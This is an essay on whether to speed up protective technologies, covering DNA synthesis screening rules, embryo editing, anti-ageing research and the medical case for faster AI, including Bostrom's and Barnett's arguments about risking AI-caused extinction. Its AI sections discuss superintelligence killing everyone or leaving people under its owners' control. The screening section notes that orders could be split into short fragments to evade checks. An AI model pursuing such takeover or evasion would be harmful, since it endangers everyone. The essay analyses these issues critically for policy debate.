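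In the United States, screening of DNA orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010 and later became a condition of federal funding. The executive order of May 2025 overturned that requirement before officials had written a replacement (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains the new rules. Scientists with federal life-science grants must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. New benchtop machines must not print a sequence that the software has not cleared. The rules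 take full effect in October 2027.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA but found several gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into pieces too short to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering a pathogen without ordering its DNA. NIST has not received enough money for the work, and companies that serve only private customers have little reason to screen.

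Congress could require every company in the DNA synthesis market to screen. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in January, and the House has its own bill, but neither has become law. Large American DNA companies support a law that applies to everyone, partly because they now compete with firms that save money by skipping screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could also spread abroad, since foreign companies will want to sell to American laboratories.

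Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of companies screen and 90 per cent of those catch a dangerous order. A company chosen at random would then stop the order 72 per cent of the time. Someone who tried five companies would still have an 81 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order, but there would be a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one of the five noticed. Screening is therefore much better at detecting dangerous buyers than at stopping them, and the new duty to report flagged orders to the FBI may be more valuable than the refusals. Detection fails if the buyer knows which companies don't screen, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that hard to discover.

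### Lions and lambs

Von Neumann's remark about lions and lambs comes from his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*. Von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought any separation of useful from harmful techniques would probably break down within a decade. He expected people to have to rely on patient, day-to-day judgement rather than a general remedy.

He was right about basic knowledge. Cheaper ways to read and write DNA help vaccine designers but would also help an attacker, and nobody can speed them up for only one of the two. He was much less right about finished products such as air filters, which no one can use to make a virus. Gain-of-function research lies in between, because the same experiment can warn of a threat and show how to create it. Selective acceleration is therefore most practical close to the point of use and least useful for general tools such as DNA synthesis,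 where the best option is usually to control access.

A related problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on it to change it easily. Even experts whose job is to foresee a technology's uses can miss them. Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to design stealth aircraft.

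Sandberg argues that a technology's harms are easier to foresee when they come from its defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. When scientists make a virus more transmissible, the intended change itself makes it more dangerous. A mirror bacterium would evade immune systems because its molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. In both cases, people can judge the main danger without waiting for an accident. People can still act early on mirror life, but they have partly missed that chance with gain-of-function research because some of its methods have been published.

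Another objection is that whoever sorts protective technology from dangerous technology gains power. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban, using arguments about the public interest. Stirling (2014) argues that powerful interests already steer innovation, and that officials then ask only whether the chosen product is tolerably safe, often too late to change much. He wants many people to explore different paths openly. Hopkins sees a danger that companies will capture the regulators of DNA screening, and firms that already own approved software would gain from rules that are hard for newcomers to meet. Nielsen adds that even the protective half of the policy moves power towards people who understand technology.

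Governments can limit this power by keeping bans narrow, publishing their reasons and setting dates for review. The American panel on pathogen research must name its members and report each year, and the White House must review the policy at least every four years. Buterin's preference for defences that people can own and inspect, such as air filters and vaccines with published designs, also helps. But publishing a vaccine's design reduces the developer's profit, so d/acc depends on donors or governments to fund development, and they have to choose what to fund.

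Full accelerationists would leave the choice to competition, because they think officials will choose badly even when they mean well. Recent American policy gives this view some support. Officials withdrew one set of DNA rules 18 months before they had a replacement, and left borderline pathogen research suspended while they wrote definitions.

This is a better argument against broad bans than against selective acceleration. Officials who fund the wrong air-cleaning device waste money, but others can still try a better one, whereas banning the wrong experiment may stop it everywhere. The argument is also no reason to expect competition to deal with the worst cases, since competition improves products by letting people learn from failures, and nobody could learn much from releasing a mirror bacterium. A government that doubts its own judgement should spend widely on protection and ban only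 a few things whose danger is plain and whose benefits are small or available another way.

### What would count as success?

The absence of pandemics is a poor test of such a policy. Suppose the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent, in line with one of the expert surveys. The chance of a decade without one is then 97 per cent, and a policy that halved the yearly risk would raise it only to 98.5 per cent. People therefore have to measure the steps that are supposed to reduce the risk.

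| Policy | Evidence that it works | Evidence that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | Fewer infections in buildings that researchers chose at random to receive it | No difference in large trials, or owners switch the equipment off |
| Early detection | Fewer days between a harmless test release and the alarm | Alarms that nobody acts on |
| Broad vaccines | Protection against strains the developers had not seen | Protection that fades before the next outbreak |
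| DNA screening | Suppliers catch secret test orders | Honest researchers wait longer or pay more |
| Limits on pathogen research | Quick decisions that a second panel would also have made | Dangerous work moves to private or foreign laboratories |
| Limits on mirror life | Funders and laboratories stop at an agreed step | Drug research on single mirror molecules stops too |

Monrad and colleagues include one measure from the right-hand column among their goals, since they want legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily. Other restraints need a similar test because they can also cause deaths from delay. Suppose one in 500 of the projects sent to the pathogen panel would lead to a vaccine that saves 10,000 lives a year, and a 90-day review delays that vaccine by 90 days. Each delay would then cause about 2,500 deaths, or five for every project reviewed. The review is still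 worthwhile if reviewing each project cuts the chance of a million-death epidemic by more than five in a million. If the wait grew to 20 months, as it could under the present suspension, the reduction would have to be nearly seven times as large.

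## Should reproductive technology and life extension be developed as fast as possible?

Limits on pathogen research can be worth some delay because an escaped germ harms people who had no say in the work. The political commentator Richard Hanania thinks reproductive technology carries no such danger, and wants it to advance "as fast and with as few guardrails as possible". He calls this bioaccelerationism, but doesn't extend it to AI, about which he feels divided.

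Hanania was writing after the company Gameto announced the first birth from Fertilo, a method that matures eggs outside the body. In ordinary *in vitro fertilisation* (IVF), a woman has 10 to 14 days of hormone injections before doctors collect her eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory. Fertilo cuts the injections to three days. Hanania gives three reasons for welcoming every such advance. New methods spread slowly, so people have time to notice faults. If something goes wrong, the harm falls on the family that chose the method. And parents want healthy, intelligent and good-looking children, which he thinks society should want too.

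### What IVF shows about slow adoption

The first IVF baby was born in 1978. In 2023 IVF still accounted for only 2.6 per cent of American births, or about 96,000, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). More than ten million people worldwide have been born through IVF, and most of them are healthy, so the critics who expected it to produce badly damaged children were wrong.

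One serious fault of IVF was that clinics often placed several embryos in the womb at once, which led to many twins and triplets, who are much more likely to be born dangerously early. Doctors knew this in the 1980s, but American clinics competed on pregnancy rates and took about three decades to make single-embryo transfers the norm. Sweden restricted most patients to one embryo in 2003, and multiple births fell from about 20% of IVF births to about 5%. Slow adoption gave people time to see the problem, but Sweden needed a restriction to solve it.

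New techniques can also spread quickly among couples who already use IVF. The first babies conceived by injecting a single sperm into an egg were born in 1992. By 1996, when the oldest of these children were four, American clinics used the technique in about a third of IVF cycles, and by 2012 they used it in about three-quarters. Slow adoption limits how many children a hidden fault affects, but researchers still have to track the children's health to find it. Some faults may not appear until late in life, and the oldest person conceived by IVF is only 48.

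### Who bears the cost?

The person most at risk from a new reproductive technique is the child, who did not choose it. Parents often accept medical risks for their children, but usually because the child is ill and stands to benefit. For example, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby with a dangerous metabolic disorder a gene-editing treatment made just for him. When parents want to alter an embryo to make their child taller, there is no illness to justify the risk.

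Hanania replies that governments do not force women to end pregnancies affected by Down's syndrome, so they can't justify stopping parents from trying new techniques that might go wrong. But forcing a woman to have an abortion is a far greater intrusion than forbidding a clinic to sell an untested procedure. He also acknowledges that Down's syndrome is costly for society, which means families don't bear the whole cost of a disability.

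The objection about consent is weaker for *embryo selection*, in which a laboratory tests a few cells from each embryo and the parents choose which one to implant. Even if they choose badly, they have not deprived the child of a better life, because another embryo would have become a different child. The objection is stronger for editing, which alters an embryo that might have become a healthy child if left alone.

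Selecting embryos would also add far fewer IQ points than the 10 Hanania imagines. Suppose a genetic score accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in IQ. Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people, so choosing the highest-scoring of five would add just under 3 points on average. A 10-point gain would need a score that accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Gains that large would probably require editing many genes at once, which nobody knows how to do safely.

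A *heritable* edit, made in an embryo, egg or sperm, can also affect people not yet born. Someone who carries one edited copy of a gene has a 50% chance of passing it to each child. If every carrier has two children, there will be one carrier on average in every later generation. *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue new molecular methods could make such edits reversible. Even so, descendants would need to know about the edit and undergo another procedure to remove it.

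### Do parents want what society wants?

When parents act to avoid serious diseases in their children, their choices mostly benefit society too. The clearest counterexample is choosing a child's sex. From the 1980s, ultrasound let parents in several Asian countries learn the sex of a fetus, and many aborted female fetuses. By the 2000s, China had about 118 newborn boys for every 100 girls, while the natural ratio is about 105. Couples got the sons they wanted, but millions of men later had little chance of finding a wife. A similar imbalance in South Korea affected a whole generation but disappeared by about 2007 as attitudes changed, so such harm need not be permanent.

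Some traits are valuable partly because they put one person ahead of another. A family that makes its son five centimetres taller may help him in sport or in finding a partner, but if every family does the same, nobody gains an advantage and all of them have paid for the procedure and taken its risks. Greater intelligence may help a student take a university place from someone else, but it may also help a scientist discover a drug that benefits everyone. Hanania argues that beauty isn't purely relative either, because people would not find the elderly much more attractive if the young disappeared. That is probably true, but looks also help people compete for partners and jobs, where rank does matter.

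Parents may also feel pressure to use a technology they dislike. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, gave Undark the example of parents who have suffered racial discrimination and could lighten their child's skin. They might find the idea abhorrent and still feel obliged to do it.

Hanania is less worried that parents will make children too alike, because some parents want professors and others want athletes. He also thinks it is inconsistent to fear the side effects of rising intelligence but not those of leaving the population's genes to chance. Both replies are reasonable and support letting parents choose among safe options, but they don't show that an untested option is safe.

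### Biotechnology that spreads

Hanania sometimes writes as though his reasons applied to all biotechnology. They fail for anything that reaches people quickly or without their agreement.

| Technology | How it spreads | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| IVF and embryo selection | One couple at a time | Mainly the mother and child |
| Heritable editing | One couple at a time, then through descendants | The child and later generations |
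| COVID-19 vaccines | To more than half of humanity in about a year | Mainly the people who take them |
| Engineered virus | From person to person, without consent | Anyone |

Someone can accept Hanania's case for IVF and still support strict rules for pathogen research, because an epidemic may become unstoppable before anyone understands what went wrong.

### Heritable editing since 2018

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to a large risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Foong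 (2025), in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, reports that he has since gone back to gene-editing research, without government support.

Gene-editing tools have improved. In 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited embryos that they did not intend to implant, using base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. They found few unwanted changes and no large deletions, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. But most of the embryos were *mosaics*, in which some cells had different DNA from others. Mosaic embryos are hard to check because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells. If a tenth of an embryo's cells carry a faulty edit, a test of five cells taken at random will miss it 59 per cent of the time. Egli's team concluded that clinical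 use would be premature.

In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on using heritable editing to start pregnancies. They argued that it was unsafe, few people needed it, and there was no ethical agreement about it. They also wanted stronger laws and no funding or academic rewards for unauthorised work (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025)). They repeated the call that November, in response to companies promoting the technology (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)). Some of the alliance's members sell treatments that edit patients' non-reproductive cells, so they have a commercial interest in the alternative, but the claim that few people need heritable editing is easy to check.

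Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by testing their embryos. Editing is necessary only if every embryo would inherit the disease and the parents don't want to adopt or use a donor. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises one of the companies, thought in 2025 that embryo editing was three to five years from clinical use. If she was right, a ban until 2035 would delay it by five to seven years and affect at most about 80 American births. The number could be larger in sub-Saharan Africa, where perhaps thousands of couples would pass sickle cell disease to every child, but few of them can afford IVF.

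Max Berry, a biotechnology entrepreneur, draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage of patients and says heritable editing is only for enhancement. Editing could also protect against common diseases such as heart disease by lowering cholesterol for life. But a child edited in 2030 would be unlikely to have a heart attack before the 2080s even without the edit, and adults can already take drugs that lower cholesterol. Any deaths from delay would therefore be far off and hard to estimate.

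Of these companies, Bootstrap Bio stopped work in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One founder, Cathy Tie, then launched Origin Genomics, which is testing its methods on cells in New York (Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Preventive is still active, and its founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that treating an adult who is already ill usually can't undo the damage (Piquard (2026), in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*).

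For about a decade, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any proposal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In July 2026 Japan made implanting one punishable by up to ten years in prison, but it still allows basic research (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026)). South Africa has withdrawn its guidance and is consulting the public (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026)). These differences matter because companies can move. The company Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson want enforceable international rules before anyone uses the technology in a clinic (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)).

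### The dragon and the deaths from ageing

Far more lives are at stake in research on ageing. *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005) tells of a dragon that eats tens of thousands of people a day, all of them old. The king builds railways to deliver the victims efficiently, and his adviser on morality praises the dignity of a finite life. A small boy says that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. The people then spend 12 years building a missile that kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late.

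The dragon in Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" represents ageing. He estimates that ageing kills about 70 people a minute, or 37 million a year, and says that if a cure came one year later, more people would die than live in Canada. He wants to extend healthy life and sees no point in adding years of sickness.

The fable also supports more caution than its moral suggests. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist says the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back four years. The king sends her back to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean 146 million deaths. The extra week is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point.

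The people in Bostrom's fable know their weapon can pierce the dragon's scales, but Bostrom admits that scientists do not agree that a cure for ageing is possible. The usual formula for deaths from delay requires a treatment, an effect and a date, and we have none of these for ageing. No regulator is holding back a proven treatment for ageing, so people who die of old age today are not yet victims of delay in the way that patients waiting for streptokinase were.

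An estimate of the life-years that faster research could save has to include the chance that it succeeds. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley imagine a treatment that postpones ageing by 20 years. If everyone would have received it, a year's delay would deprive 37 million people of up to 20 years each, or up to about 740 million life-years in total. If more research had a 10 per cent chance of bringing the treatment forward by a year, the expected gain would be up to 74 million life-years, more than are lost to malaria in a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected gain would be up to 74,000 life-years, and nobody has good evidence for either probability.

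### What trials have found

Some drugs slow ageing in animals. Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent transplant rejection, lengthens healthy life in mice by about 25 per cent. In 2005 Bostrom cited early results suggesting that eating less also slows ageing in monkeys, but two long studies later gave conflicting results on whether it made them live longer.

| Treatment | People tested | Result |
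|---|---|---|
| Eating about 12% less for two years | About 220 healthy adults | One blood measure of ageing slowed by 2 to 3%, while two others did not change |
| Low-dose rapamycin for about a year | About 115 healthy adults | No change in abdominal fat, the main measure |
| A drug that acts in a similar way to rapamycin | About 1,000 older people | Did not prevent respiratory illness |
| Metformin, a diabetes drug, followed for about 21 years | About 2,100 people at high risk of diabetes, half of them first given placebo | No fall in deaths, though some of the placebo group later took metformin |

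None of these trials showed that a drug makes healthy people live longer. Blood tests of "biological age" might give quicker answers, but researchers have not shown that a treatment that improves the results also lengthens life. American researchers designed a six-year trial of metformin in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 to test whether it postpones several diseases of ageing at once. The FDA accepted the idea in 2015, but by 2024 the organisers had not raised the money. Metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company would profit much if the trial succeeded.

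Lack of money is therefore a bigger obstacle than regulation for now. Kuruc and Manley calculate that less than 1 per cent of American federal spending on medical research goes to the basic biology of ageing. More funding would carry little risk of catastrophe, since a drug for ageing does not spread by itself. But approving one on weak evidence could do serious harm, because healthy people might take it for decades. If 100 million people took a drug that killed one in 10,000 of them each year, it would cause 10,000 deaths a year.

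### Would longer lives be good for society?

Kuruc and Manley write that the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in about 2086 and then fall, and that adding 20 years to everyone's life from 2050 would delay the peak only to about 2100. For a 20-year gain, this answers the common worry that longer lives would overcrowd the world, though ending ageing altogether would be harder to accommodate.

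Kuruc and Manley also expect longer lives to make people richer. If people worked for 60 years instead of 40, the workforce would grow by half while the population grew by a quarter. They say this would raise income per person by 25 per cent, but the correct figure is 20 per cent, because 1.5 divided by 1.25 is 1.2. They expect a further gain because a larger population would produce more ideas. Both gains depend on people working longer. If everyone still retired at the same age, income per person would fall by 20 per cent under the first calculation.

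Another fear is that dictators would live longer. Kuruc and Manley cite research showing that a dictator's natural death rarely brings down the regime. But the death can still benefit people when the regime survives. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, the Soviet government announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. A similar worry is that longer lives would slow science, because it advances when eminent scientists die and make room for newcomers. Kuruc and Manley answer that a richer world could pay for more research posts, and that ageing itself makes some scientists less open to new ideas.

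One reply to the view that death at around 80 gives life its meaning is a thought experiment. If humans naturally stayed healthy for 20 years longer than they do now, nobody would propose making them age earlier to give their lives more meaning. This is a good reason to suspect that people defend the present lifespan because they are used to it. The thought experiment does not address the burden of changing pensions and careers, which people would have to bear even if they preferred the longer life.

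Rich people would probably get the treatment first. Kuruc and Manley point out that sanitation also reached the rich first, and that discovering a treatment sooner would probably get it to the poor sooner. The treatment might help poor manual workers most, because they depend on their bodies for income and often have no pension. That benefit would depend on the treatment's price and on whether clinics could deliver it, as was the case with COVID-19 vaccines.

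## Does the case for faster medicine also support faster AI?

The argument that delaying medicines causes deaths was made about drug regulators before it was applied to AI. Some researchers hope that AI will find cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, as well as a drug that makes healthy people live longer, which researchers have not yet found. If they are right, slowing AI also delays these treatments, and some people will die because of the delay.

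Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, made the medical case for AI in detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of copies. Once it exists, he expects biology to make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes this prediction. Amodei's company sells AI, which gives him a commercial interest in optimistic predictions, but he explains his reasoning.

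Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR is an example. Scientists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds such discoveries back, and that an AI that worked as a biologist, designing experiments and directing laboratories, could make them at least ten times as often.

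He also lists things that intelligence cannot speed up much. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments take months, and trials in people take years. Suppose researchers need five years to find a drug and five more to test it. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the drug arrives after five and a half years instead of ten, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. AI might find ten drugs in the time it used to take to find one, but each would still need patients for its trials.

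Amodei suggested in an interview that better-designed drugs could cut trials to about a year. Teslo calls this flawed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, because the main barriers are rarely a lack of intelligence. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients for the same certainty, but measuring survival still takes years when a disease kills slowly. The trial that followed men with early prostate cancer for nine years could not have measured survival in one year, however good the treatment was.

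### What AI has delivered in medicine

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. But AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) shows that by autumn 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed.

The closest example is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. It beat a rival pill in a Phase 3 trial (Taylor, *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*, 2026). The final round of testing enrolled nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026), and the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Even this example is doubtful, because the company that discovered the drug combined machine learning with ordinary physics simulations,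 and there is no agreement on how much AI must be involved for a drug to count as an AI drug. Psoriasis also rarely kills, so the drug will not save many lives.

Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, found that few AI drugs had reached human trials. Those that had were passing Phase 1 more often than other drugs, though the advantage may not last. One AI drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. Passing Phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works, because that phase mainly tests safety. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 70 to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, the share of drugs that pass all three phases would rise only from about 6 to 8 per cent.

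None of this refutes Amodei, because his five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives, which in 2024 he thought might happen as early as 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. At the present pace of testing, though, a drug AI designs today would reach American patients in the early to mid-2030s. His timetable would therefore require either that AI make most of the discoveries very soon or that trials become shorter.

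### Nearly a billion deaths?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, argues that if AI came a decade later, nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing whom faster medicine might have saved. This estimate is too high, because about 62 million people die each year from all causes, or 620 million in a decade, and even that many could be saved only if AI were capable of preventing every death.

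Barnett would still accept a year's delay to lower the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, both choices lead to fewer expected deaths.

| Delay | Fall in extinction risk | Most lives the delay could cost | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 62 million | 800 million |
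| 10 years | 1 point | 620 million | 80 million |

On these figures, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to break even. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, 0.4 points would be enough.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* would wait much longer, because extinction would also destroy the distant future. Barnett replies that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxy, so the loss would be eight billion lives and not the whole future. His reply works only if a civilisation of machines would be worth having. Some of his critics doubt that machines would be conscious, but Barnett thinks this doubt is confused.

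His view also depends on two factual claims, that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely lower the risk. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. Using today's AI may reveal many faults in the same way, but nobody could learn from a fault that killed everyone.

### Bostrom's surgery

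Bostrom reached a conclusion close to Barnett's in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a paper about AI far more capable than people. He considers only people alive today, as in a person-affecting view, and compares them to a patient with heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would find a way to keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose risk of dying is about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

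*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The general rule is

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)*

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

| Years left after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, same quality of life | Highest risk worth taking, life twice as good |
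|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% |

The 97 per cent figure therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, which would still be a huge medical achievement, people who cared only about how long they lived should refuse any risk above one in three.

### How long should people wait?

A patient can also postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

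*t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which it falls. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. These are some of its results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% | Risk left at launch if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 50% |
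| 5% | None | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon finished. If people count each future year as worth 3 per cent less than the one before, the nine-year delay in the second row becomes 15 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to about six years.

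The model overstates the current death rate, which makes its best delay too short. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a one in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive will die decades from now. Using today's death rate raises the best delay from nine years to about 28. That is too long, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best delay lies between those figures.

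Safety research may also go faster at some times than at others. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it has been built but not yet deployed, they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at the start of this stage, then about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If tests can show how dangerous the system is, he would replace the fixed pause with a rule to deploy it after repeated passes and keep working on it after failures. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait after a failed test.

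Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether AI systems have moral status. He does not recommend any policy, because nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. A badly designed pause might push the work into secret military projects or less careful countries. A pause that came too early might make people unwilling to try another, and a temporary one might become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, since that requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up.

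### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström expresses shock that Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on existential risk, left future people out of the calculation. He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an excuse. If critics call the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies, while readers remember that rushing is justified. Replying to critics on a forum, Bostrom did say that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately, as he examined the opposite view in 2003. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and the paper states the restriction at the start. But the comparison with surgery is easy to quote without that restriction, and the comparison fails for anyone who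 thinks humanity's future matters beyond the people now alive.

Many living people want their grandchildren to have children, or want the world to go on after them, and a count of their own life-years leaves this out. Bostrom considers people's concern for one another, but only among those already alive, and he expects young people's worry about their parents to roughly balance old people's worry about their grandchildren. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would think you were mad if you offered them a life of 1,000 years in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill them in 2030. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When Bostrom gives later years less weight to allow for this, the delays get longer.

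Häggström's other complaint is about consent. A heart patient agrees to the operation, but a few companies or governments could launch superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people. Häggström thinks they should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would not remove the conflict, because people have different amounts to lose. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch immediately for someone with ten years left and to wait 15 years for someone with 60 years left. A majority that chose to wait would also be deciding for the old and the sick. Launching would still be a different kind of imposition, because a launch that went wrong would also kill everyone who had voted against it.

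One forum critic objected to the rule itself. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. If a superintelligence were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 more years each, the average remaining life would be 42 years, two more than now. The rule therefore permits killing 7.8 billion people to extend the lives of 240 million. The critic thinks the original gamble, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies, is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

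Bostrom replied that 97 per cent is only the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that this does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology continue. The first reply is correct, so nobody should cite the 97 per cent as a risk worth taking. The second is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32 per cent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting something happen. Any rule that only adds up life-years, including those economists use for drugs, has this problem, but drug regulators never face a case this extreme.

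Another critic thought Bostrom's formula should include a fourth outcome besides long life, ordinary life and death, in which AI leaves most people permanently under the control of whoever owns it. If that outcome is worse than death, the highest acceptable risk is lower than the formula gives.

### Biological tools or general AI?

A reader of Barnett's argument suggested developing biological tools such as AlphaFold faster while slowing the general language models that cause most of the worry. This is selective acceleration applied to AI, and it would avoid the dilemma if the narrow tools could do most of the medical research.

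Barnett expects AlphaFold to do far less for health than general AI agents that can take over many kinds of human work, because medicine needs factories, hospitals and supply chains as well as ideas. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depend on other industries, such as liquid helium production. He thinks general AI is dangerous for the same reason it is useful, so nobody can remove the danger and keep the benefit. Amodei's case also depends on general systems, since he imagines an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does and warns against thinking of it as a tool for analysing data.

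Barnett is probably right that better predictions of protein shapes will not cure most diseases by themselves. But his MRI example also weakens the case for hurrying general AI, which would have to wait for the same factories and trials. Companies could also slow the development of more powerful general models while biologists go on using the existing ones. Medicine would then lose only the difference between today's models and their successors, though Barnett and Amodei both expect that difference to be very large. (The biological tools are not harmless either, since they could also help someone design a pathogen.)

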